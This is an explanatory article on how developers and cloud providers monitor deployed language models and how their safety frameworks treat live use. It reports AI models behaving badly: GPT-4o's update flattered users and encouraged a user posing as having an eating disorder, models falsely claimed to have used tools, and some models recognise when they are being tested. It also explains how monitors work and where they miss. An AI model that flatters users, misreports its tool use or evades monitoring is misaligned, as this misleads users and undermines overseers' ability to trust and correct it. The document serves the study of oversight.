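# Runtime monitoring of deployed AI models as a complement to pre-release safety commitments

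## What release-time commitments and runtime monitoring are

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish policies on when they may release a new model. These policies, known as safety frameworks, specify the safeguards a model must have given the capabilities it shows in testing. For example, if tests show that a model could give a novice real help with a biological weapon, the developer may have to add stronger protections or hold the model back. Developers run these tests, called pre-release evaluations, before users get access.

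Runtime monitoring means observing a deployed model's inputs, outputs and actions as they happen or soon after. Software companies have long monitored their products this way, but the practice is newer and much less settled for AI models.

An evaluation supports a general claim about a model, such as how often it failed on certain tasks with certain settings. Testers cannot check the model's answer to a particular user's question before release, because that answer does not exist yet.

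### From a customer's question to a stored record

A shop that sells cleaning products has a chatbot on its website, and a customer asks it which bathroom cleaners she must never mix. The shop rents access to the chatbot's model from a cloud provider instead of training its own. The provider's computers run the trained model on her question and produce an answer a few characters at a time, a process called inference. Inference does not change the model, so any record of the exchange has to come from the software around the model.

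Microsoft sells access to models by OpenAI and other developers, and its data-privacy documentation describes how its software monitors them. While a model generates an answer, classifiers check both the question and the answer for harmful content, and the service filters the answer according to configured thresholds. If nothing exceeds the thresholds, the customer receives the answer. Microsoft does not store the text to do this filtering.

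A second system looks at longer stretches of use. According to Microsoft's page on abuse monitoring, algorithms score how often and how severely an account's traffic triggers the classifiers, and whether the pattern suggests intent. They may then pull a sample of the suspicious exchanges for review. By default, another language model reviews them and the monitoring system keeps no copy, but an authorised employee may read the text if the automated review's confidence is too low. When review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails its customer, which here is the shop and not the woman with the bathroom cleaners. The customer usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem, and can lose access if the abuse is severe or continues.

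Her question is harmless, though it shares some words with harmful ones, and a classifier that flagged it would have raised a false alarm. Depending on settings she cannot see, the text of the exchange may be stored in full or not at all. The shop may have turned on a feature that stores every question and answer, which it can delete at any time. A business with highly confidential data can apply for an exemption from Microsoft's storage and human review for abuse monitoring. If it is exempt, the "ContentLogging" field in its account settings reads "false". Microsoft warns that detection of abuse may then be less accurate.

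### Checks before the user sees the answer, and checks after

An output classifier is a second model that evaluates a conversation or an output and can block it or flag it. To block an answer, it has to finish before the user receives it, which limits how long it can take and how much it can cost. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that must process trillions of tokens (fragments of words) while limiting both computing costs and interventions against harmless content. Anthropic's system can also steer a reply instead of blocking it, by giving the main model extra instructions when a classifier detects a likely request for spam or malware. It stops the reply altogether only in a narrow set of cases.

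Monitoring that takes place after a model has answered can compare many interactions. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries to find accounts whose conduct appears harmful only in aggregate. The standard example is an automated influence operation, in which each requested post may be ordinary enough to pass a filter that checks one post at a time. Later analysis cannot stop a user from obtaining a single dangerous answer on the first attempt, because it begins only after the user has the answer. Developers therefore tend to want both real-time checks and later analysis, and Anthropic's report on the stricter safeguards it calls ASL-3 treats real-time classifiers and offline monitoring as separate measures.

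False alarms also affect people differently depending on when the check runs. A false alarm in a blocking check immediately denies a user a legitimate answer. In a later check, it takes up a reviewer's time and may expose a private conversation to a stranger.

### The steps of monitoring

Both kinds of check belong to a longer chain of work:

1. Collect: the monitor has to receive the traffic. Its coverage is the share of the traffic in scope that it actually examines, and a detector that sees only a company's own app finds nothing in what business customers send by other routes.
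2. Detect: a classifier, a rule or a person picks out the suspicious cases. Every harmful case that goes unflagged is a miss.
3. Triage: someone sorts the flagged cases by urgency and escalates the serious ones, which means passing them to a person or team that can act.
4. Act: that team blocks, warns, suspends an account, repairs a safeguard or withdraws the model.
5. Record: the operator keeps a log of what went into the system, what came out and under which settings.
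6. Report: the operator tells the people outside who need to know, such as affected customers, other developers or an authority.

A failure at any step undermines the others. An excellent classifier achieves little if nobody reads its alerts, and a quick suspension without a log leaves an outside investigator with only the company's word. Even modest losses at each step compound. If a monitor examines 90% of the traffic and catches 90% of the harmful cases in it, reviewers correctly escalate 90% of those, and the company acts on 90% of the escalated cases, then about 66% of harmful cases get a response (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

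Recording is listed fifth because a complete record includes what the operator did about the case. But inputs and outputs have to be stored from the first step, because nobody can recover them later if no system kept them.

### Why a clean test leaves room for many failures

This effort is justified mainly because pre-release evaluations are far from able to rule out harmful outputs, as simple statistics show.

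If testers run 10,000 independent tests and see no failures, they can rule out failure rates above about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, but they can't rule out lower rates. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which is about 5% when *p* is 3 in 10,000 and smaller when *p* is higher. In general, *n* tests without a failure give an upper limit of roughly 3/*n* at the same confidence level. At 100 million conversations a day, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 means 30,000 failures a day.

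That figure is an upper bound. The test result is also consistent with 30 failures a day, or with none. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the testers would need about 300 million tests without a failure.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) does similar arithmetic (a one-in-a-million failure, at a million queries a day, happens once a day on average) and adds an experiment. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same request can draw different answers. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to five small open models and compared one answer per request with 10,000. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, the best performer. These percentages do not carry over to ordinary traffic, because the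 models are far smaller than the ones behind the large chatbots and the requests were chosen to be harmful. An automatic judge scored the answers, and with 10,000 per request, even rare mistakes could inflate the count. The direction of the result is still hard to explain away, and it suggests that testing one answer per request is a poor guide to what a model will produce over thousands of answers.

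Better statistics can narrow the gap. Angell and colleagues draw samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, where harmful answers are common, and reweight them to estimate how rare such answers are in the real one. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the real model directly. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query elicits the bad behaviour, and find that the highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way with the number of queries. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 to forecast misuse, their estimates were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Such forecasts are useful to a developer, but an error of a factor of ten could mean 30,000 failures a day instead of 3,000, and 90,000 queries is a tiny fraction of a day's use.

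### The assumption that tests resemble real use

The calculation above assumes that the 10,000 tests are independent draws from the same population as the 100 million conversations. Jones and colleagues make that assumption openly. They forecast failures that appear because of scale and set aside failures that appear because live queries differ from test queries. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists three requirements for an inference from tests to deployment: a sample large enough to tell signal from noise, test inputs that represent real ones, and robustness that extends beyond the specific items in the test. Ten thousand clean results help with only the first requirement, and they help less than it seems if the testers wrote 10,000 variations on 200 prompts.

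Tests often differ from how models are used in practice. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats. It also warns that tests of the bare model mischaracterise models that will later run as agents, working through many steps with tools such as a browser or a terminal. Angell and colleagues found in experiments that innocent rephrasings of a query could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Some models can also tell when they are being tested.

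Pre-release testers also cannot sample from uses that nobody has listed. Most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). The list also changes after release. Anthropic expects the effectiveness of its safeguards to shift as attackers and defenders adapt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions.

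Live traffic has the great advantage of showing how a model behaves in actual use, but its failures can still be hard to find. Most engineers would be pleased with a detector that catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a thousand. If it examined all 100 million daily conversations, 30,000 of which are failures, it would flag 28,500 real failures along with about 100,000 false alarms, and someone would have to sort them every day.

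### What NIST learned from practitioners

The broadest survey of how well organisations monitor deployed AI comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) gives three reasons for monitoring after release: to validate that a system works reliably in real conditions, to track unforeseen outputs, and to identify unexpected consequences when organisations put AI into new or changing settings. The arithmetic of rare failures applies mainly to the second reason, and testing the model alone can reveal almost nothing about the third.

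They sort monitoring into six categories, each with its own difficulties.

| Category | Guiding question | A difficulty that Rao and colleagues list |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Detecting a gradual decline in performance |
| Operational | Is service consistent across the infrastructure? | Fragmented logging |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Limited understanding of what users intend |
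| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Detecting deceptive behaviour by a model |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to laws and directives? | Little tracking of violations of the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Capturing large-scale harms in incident logs |

The categories come from three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. One workshop had 33 federal staff, another had 26 outside experts, and the largest had 157 members of a NIST consortium. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by theme. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes, and the review covers literature only up to June 2025. The result is a well-organised account of what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how many harmful outputs any monitor catches. Its central finding is that people across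 the field agree that monitoring is necessary, while best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary are still "nascent".

Logging and information sharing are both weak. A deployed system may spread one task over many machines and services, each with its own log, and piecing these together afterwards is hard. Multiple agents make this harder, because communication delays make it impossible to record all their states at the same instant. Sharing information between companies is also difficult. In the case of the cleaning shop, the model's developer does not know how people use the model unless the shop or the cloud provider monitors that use and reports it. Both may have reasons not to. Logs can contain personal data that the law forbids them to share without consent, contracts with business customers may promise confidentiality, and workshop participants saw little incentive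 to report incidents. One participant asked where to report a model's behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security hole. Another found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

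## What three developers' safety frameworks say about live use

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish safety frameworks, but critics often say these don't cover models after release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025.

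All three developers count monitoring among their safeguards, and Anthropic reassesses models that have been on the market for months, so the criticism is wrong as stated. But none of the frameworks includes a figure for how well monitoring works or a way for outsiders to check that a safeguard ran on a particular day.

The frameworks also cover only extreme harms. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a chatbot told the shop's customer to mix two bathroom cleaners, she could die, and the harm would still be far below that threshold. OpenAI deals with lesser harms through other rules and safeguards, and in 2025 it moved persuasion out of the framework because the risk did not fit its criteria. Anthropic addresses other concerns through its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. Even a developer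 that fully complied with its framework would therefore need other policies to deal with most of what goes wrong in live use.

### What starts an assessment

OpenAI assesses every frontier model (a model at the leading edge of capability) that it plans to release, and any agent that substantially advances what its systems can do, even if only staff will use it. A significant change in access, such as letting customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), can also require a new assessment. OpenAI runs automated tests first, and its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. A model reaches the "High" level if, for example, it gives a novice meaningful help with a known biological threat. The group then assesses the planned safeguards before release. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice.

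Minor updates usually get lighter treatment. If OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses a model below the High level, the new version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have risen significantly. That makes sense in a framework about dangerous capabilities, but an update can greatly change a model's behaviour without making it more capable.

The evidence behind these assessments comes mostly from tests. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the level above High, in an upcoming model called Astra. It based this on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. The public could not use Astra yet, so the evidence could not have included ordinary live traffic.

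Anthropic once worked in much the same way. An earlier edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if its capabilities were far enough from a danger threshold or the required safeguards were in place. Since February 2026, Anthropic has instead assessed its models on a regular schedule, publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models and some that only its staff use. It reassesses a model even if the model has been on sale unchanged for a year. Releasing a significantly more capable model requires a separate analysis.

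Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests to check whether a model is approaching what it calls a critical capability level. If the model has reached one, staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body must accept the case before general release.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
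| Trigger for an assessment | The calendar, or a much more capable model | A planned release, or a major change in access | Tests that show a model near a critical capability level |
| Object of the assessment | Models, threats and safeguards together | The model's capabilities, then the safeguards | The model's capabilities, then the safeguards |
| Role of monitoring after release | Part of the protections it promises to maintain | One of three ways to argue that misuse is under control | One of several possible safeguards |
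| Figures in the framework for coverage, misses and response time | None | None | None |
| Grounds for a new look | The next Risk Report | Evidence that safeguards are failing, or changed access | New test results or a revised view of the threat |

### Changes in 2026

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July. Version 3.0 was a comprehensive rewrite that separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic reasons that the overall risk depends on several developers, and that if the careful ones stop while the others carry on, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of AI development.

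Under the recommendations for chemical and biological weapons, a developer should make a strong argument that its products will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That will probably require restrictions on what the model does, or monitoring that detects violations quickly, along with evidence that users cannot easily get around these measures. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for known types of weapon but offers no guarantee, because attackers keep adapting. The research organisation GovAI has mixed feelings about the change. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but worries that other developers will treat the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

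OpenAI added a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. By August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds.

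The 2025 edition of OpenAI's framework required OpenAI to halt further development of any Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it first. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* and described the safeguards this required, but the announcement still linked to the 2025 edition, which does not specify them.

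### How monitoring enters the argument for release

To release a model at the High level, OpenAI has to argue that it has dealt with every plausible known route to severe harm. For misuse by customers, it can rely on one or more of three claims. Robustness is the claim that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, for instance because it refuses. Trust-based access is the claim that the people who can use the model will not abuse it. Usage monitoring is the claim that, although the model will sometimes help the wrong person, monitors will catch that person before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.

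OpenAI gives examples of monitoring and enforcement measures but does not commit to any of them for a given release. Other models could examine requests, answers and patterns of use, with automatic blocking where possible and human review otherwise. OpenAI might also ban users and contact law enforcement. In principle, it could release a High model relying only on refusals, with hardly any monitoring.

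OpenAI asks for enforcement "within an acceptable time frame" but does not define it. Suspending an account on the third day may be soon enough to stop an influence campaign, but it would be too late to prevent a single dangerous answer.

Anthropic makes a firmer promise about its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, saying it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it deployed, and continual efforts to find new ways users might defeat them. Once a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must also keep its practice in line with the description or track and report noteworthy changes. This gives critics something to hold the company to, although it can still alter a safeguard if it reports the change and tries not to raise the risk significantly.

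In October 2024, Anthropic described in more detail how it planned to monitor live use. Anthropic (2026) still lists these plans on the policy's update page, marked as non-binding. Real-time classifiers would update their score as each token of an answer arrived. A slower system would use a cheap model to scan exchanges and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model. Its findings would help retrain the real-time classifiers. This design saves a lot of money because the stronger model reads only a small part of the traffic, but anything the cheap model misses never reaches it.

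Anthropic also plans to collect logs of all critical AI-development work inside the company and have AI systems search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has an appendix on its monitoring of internal use, with evaluations of the automated part and a section on limitations. Internal monitoring matters because Anthropic's own models do much of its work, but it is a different task from monitoring customers.

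### Measures without published results

OpenAI requires its staff to choose a way to measure each safeguard's efficacy and a threshold the safeguard must meet. For monitoring, it suggests measures including precision (the share of flagged cases that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags). It also suggests comparing reviewers' response times with their targets, timing how long it takes to fix a newly discovered weakness, and counting how many accounts testers can open without detection.

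The framework doesn't include the thresholds or the results. A monitor that catches 60% of harmful cases and one that catches 99% could both pass, depending on where OpenAI sets the thresholds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, and that the document therefore isn't much of a commitment.

Most of the numbers in Anthropic's policy concern paperwork, such as the 30 days an external reviewer has to comment on a Risk Report. Anthropic explains that it cannot yet specify which tests and safeguards future models will need, and that fixed lists of controls proved too rigid. This is a fair argument against writing a classifier's target recall into a policy for years ahead, but a much weaker one against publishing last quarter's results.

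Some figures appear elsewhere. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In August, that target covered training runs, evaluations and tool-using work by its most advanced models, but not ordinary ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes monitoring in "most" internal and external deployment settings. "Most" could mean 51% or 99%, and a count of settings does not show how much traffic each one carries.

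One of Anthropic's safety goals was to build an internal method that could find weaknesses in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company achieved this in October 2026, about three months early. The company compared an automated system with the bounties it had run against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The result is encouraging, but it concerns how well Anthropic looks for flaws and gives only indirect evidence of how many harmful requests get through in live use.

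### What reopens a decision

If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it promises to check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are still sufficient. It can also fast-track urgent cases to its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI treats any one-time test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what users may eventually be able to do with it, which is a good reason to keep checking those capabilities after release.

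Much of the evidence has to come from the monitors themselves, which is a problem because a fall in alerts may mean either that fewer people are attempting misuse or that the classifier has stopped working. An operator can check by sending known harmful cases through the live system and seeing whether the monitor catches them. OpenAI says it prefers continuous testing of this general kind to occasional safety drills, but it does not commit to a schedule.

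Anthropic's schedule has an advantage here because a new Risk Report is due whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. Each report must also discuss noteworthy changes in the safeguards since the previous one. This is closer to established risk-management standards. Ziosi and colleagues observe that most of these standards treat monitoring and review as activities that run alongside every other stage. Google DeepMind also commits to revisiting a safety case after release as its tests and its understanding of the threat change.

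Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI commits to a particular action, such as withdrawing the model, when a safeguard fails in live use. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide what to do. At OpenAI, the leadership decides, and the board can reverse its decision.

### Whether an outsider could check

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a classifier ran on a particular answer to a user. She could learn from a Risk Report which safeguards Anthropic had in place on the report's coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic also promises to disclose deviations it considers noteworthy, including temporary ones, generally in later reports. If the classifier failed the day after the coverage date, she might wait about seven months for the disclosure, because the current report could take 30 days to come out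 and the next up to six months more.

External reviewers receive an almost unredacted Risk Report and publish their views on its evidence and reasoning. Anthropic has to arrange such a review if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and its redactions are so extensive that outside readers can't judge the conclusions. It also has to arrange one if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a formal role in Anthropic's governance, asks for it. A separate outside review, roughly once a year, checks whether the company followed its main procedures but does not judge the substantive outcomes. Anthropic doesn't promise either group of reviewers access to logs of live traffic.

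Reviewers can still disagree with the company. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, questioned the methodology of a Risk Report while affirming that the risk was low. Such scrutiny helps in judging an argument, but it can't establish what happened at a particular time. As GovAI puts it, the new reports "still largely rely on self-reporting".

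At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, and staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously. OpenAI's staff can also raise concerns and ask for summaries of test results, though the company may withhold highly sensitive information.

OpenAI will have outside parties test its safeguards if it decides that a release warrants it and good testing is available. Its framework also gives an example closer to what the investigator needs, a database of agents' actions that nobody can edit and that monitors review afterwards. OpenAI lists this as a possible protection against a model that pursues harmful aims of its own, but does not promise to build it. Even if the record were perfect, an outsider could use it only if the company let her read it. In September 2026 OpenAI recommended tamper-proof storage for agents' transcripts, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans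 to make training AI models safer*. Those guidelines cover only one stage of training, and OpenAI said they do not extend to deployment.

### Reasons for withholding detail

Anthropic lists legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and personal privacy as grounds for redacting details, and OpenAI mentions intellectual property and safety. The safety concern is serious because a criminal who knew exactly what a monitor looks for, or how long reviewers take to read an alert, could plan accordingly.

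Privacy, security and trade secrecy justify withholding some details of monitoring much more than others. A developer can protect users' privacy by withholding their conversations and still publish how many a monitor examined last quarter. An overall coverage figure would help attackers much less than a breakdown by product, which might lead them to the least protected one. Trade secrecy may justify withholding a classifier's design, but it is a poor reason to conceal whether the classifier was running.

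The developers could therefore publish more than they do, though a single average can mislead. Coverage could be 99% overall but zero on a small service that attracts abusers. A reviewer who sees the detailed figures in confidence could catch this without revealing the gap to attackers, and Anthropic's arrangement for external review could serve as a model. Since version 3.4, Anthropic must also disclose each redaction in the public report and aims to justify it briefly, but it warns that many of these justifications will be very general.

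### When the developer publishes the weights

All these arrangements depend on the developer running the model. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers. If the cleaning shop did this, its customers' questions would go to the shop's own server. The developer would not see the questions or the answers, so it could not block a dangerous reply or notice a pattern across accounts. The shop, or a cloud company that hosts the model, could do its own monitoring, but the developer has no technical way to make them do so.

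When a developer releases a model's weights, robustness is the only one of OpenAI's three claims about misuse still available. The developer can't monitor usage, and trust-based access means little once anyone can download the model. Robustness is also harder to establish, because users can retrain the model. OpenAI therefore counts the release of weights as a change that may require a new assessment, and its testers should fine-tune the model to see what others could turn it into. Preventing misuse depends entirely on the release decision, which the developer has to make with pre-release evidence alone.

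Mistakes in open-weight models are also harder to correct. Suppose a model gives 30 harmful answers a day and somebody discovers the fault after ten days. If the developer hosts the model and successfully fixes it that day, the total is 300. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. If everyone kept using the old one at the same rate, it would produce nearly 11,000 harmful answers in a year.

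Unlike with most hosted models, researchers can examine and test the exact model when its weights are open, without the developer's permission and for as long as they like. They still learn nothing about what other people do with their own copies.

Stealing a model's weights can have the same effect as publishing them, because a thief can run the copy without the developer's classifiers, account bans or logs. This is one reason Anthropic considers the theft of weights alongside misuse of its products. A developer that wants to monitor how people use its model first has to keep the weights secure.

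## The GPT-4o sycophancy update and tests built from live conversations

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. Flattery is not one of the dangerous capabilities in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI had no reason under the framework to hold the update back.

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. The updated GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). When a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT to celebrate the feeling of hunger, it complied, according to a Bloomberg report recounted in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

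### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI makes such updates partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and incorporated fresher data.

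Each change looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings probably made the model more agreeable. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some conversations, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

The results before launch were mostly favourable. The model generally scored well when OpenAI ran it on fixed sets of prompts, including on behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version while others kept the old one. Those with the new version seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how much they used it.

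The paid testers who chat with each new model before launch were less sure, and some said this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the good test results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend as users complained that the model had become worse, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's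 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a few days were enough for many people to encounter the fault.

### What monitoring could have caught

The GPT-4o update went wrong because OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, its live trial rewarded the behaviour, and it overruled its testers. Runtime monitoring could have helped a lot with the missing test, somewhat with the misleading trial, and very little with the decision to overrule the testers.

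OpenAI could have made up for the missing test by having another model score a random sample of live answers from both versions for sycophancy. It did something similar with GPT-5. In early A/B tests, GPT-5's standard model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying users than the latest GPT-4o did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 to 0.052, or about 64%. The two measurements agree well, but OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 on a sycophancy score. If the same scorer judged the results, GPT-5 may partly have learned to produce answers that it rates well.

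A measurement like this during the April trial would probably have revealed the problem before the update reached everyone, but someone would first have had to decide that sycophancy was worth measuring. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

Monitoring thumbs-up ratings more closely would have made matters worse. The launch would have looked successful, because the same kind of rating had helped train the model to please users. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Users rate one answer at a time, and may enjoy a compliment at first but grow to distrust repeated ones. A monitor for sycophancy therefore needs a signal that does not depend on the user's approval, such as how often the model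 endorses a plan it ought to question.

Users' moods are another possible signal. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for users who became more upset and assess whether the model had caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain breaches of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, received code that deleted entire rows, and complained of losing everything. A mood monitor is well suited to catching that kind of failure. It would probably be worse at catching flattery, which tends to please people, although the judges also found some faults that users apparently hadn't noticed.

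OpenAI already had the testers' warning when it decided to launch, so no monitor could have fixed that decision. The blogger Simon Willison considers this the biggest mistake of the episode. The warning was vague, but it was a good reason to release the update slowly and have people read some live conversations before expanding the release. OpenAI has since promised to block a launch over behavioural problems even if the A/B test looks good, and to publish the known limitations of small updates. It had not announced the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

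Public complaints revealed the fault fairly quickly in this case because it was conspicuous and appeared in ordinary conversations. Users are unlikely to complain as much about a fault that affects one answer in 50,000, or one they cannot recognise.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has since developed a way to look for such faults before release, using conversations people have already had with an older model. It has called these tests production evaluations and, more recently, deployment simulation. The fullest description comes from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The method has five steps:

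1. Sample: researchers pick users' messages at random from recent conversations. They keep each conversation up to that message and remove the old model's reply and everything after it.
2. Answer: the new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those in the live product.
3. Search: an automated audit looks through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
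4. Forecast: another model grades the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies becomes the forecast for live use.
5. Check: after release, the researchers run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The last step is a form of runtime monitoring, and it gives OpenAI a measured failure rate to compare with a written prediction, which the April 2025 trial lacked.

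The main experiments used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, after software had removed account identifiers and identifiable personal information. The researchers excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, employees' traffic, enterprise accounts and anything sent through OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to connect to its models. The cleaning shop's chatbot would therefore contribute nothing to the forecast, which might not hold for the shop.

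Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims about having used a tool, with GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, but the comparisons for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

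### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that half the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the observed rate. If 10 replies in 100,000 were bad, a typical forecast might have been 15 or about 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times greater. Selected GPT-5.4 results show how much the accuracy varied.

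| Bad replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, as the simulation had predicted. Calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search, was 21 times as common as predicted.

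The simulation did well at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. OpenAI's usual alternative is a set of difficult prompts that have drawn bad answers from earlier models. In the 13 cases where the two could be compared and the real rate changed by at least half, the simulation got the direction right 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times. That's a large difference, but the sample is small.

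The simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rate of misbehavior more accurately in 11 of the 20 categories than simply assuming it would match GPT-5.2's, but on average it was no better. Its advantage was mainly in the 11 categories where rates changed substantially, of which it predicted 8 more accurately. Developers most need to know about these cases, but they can't tell beforehand which they will be.

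OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, meaning that the researchers filed them publicly before seeing the results, but this needs qualifying. Williams and colleagues filed a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, and replaced it on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The first set did not significantly outperform either the difficult prompts or the assumption of no change. The revised set did better, but after seeing the outcomes the researchers found errors in the figures for both alternatives. Once they corrected these, the simulation's lead over the difficult prompts was only just statistically significant, and they say nobody should treat it as confirmation.

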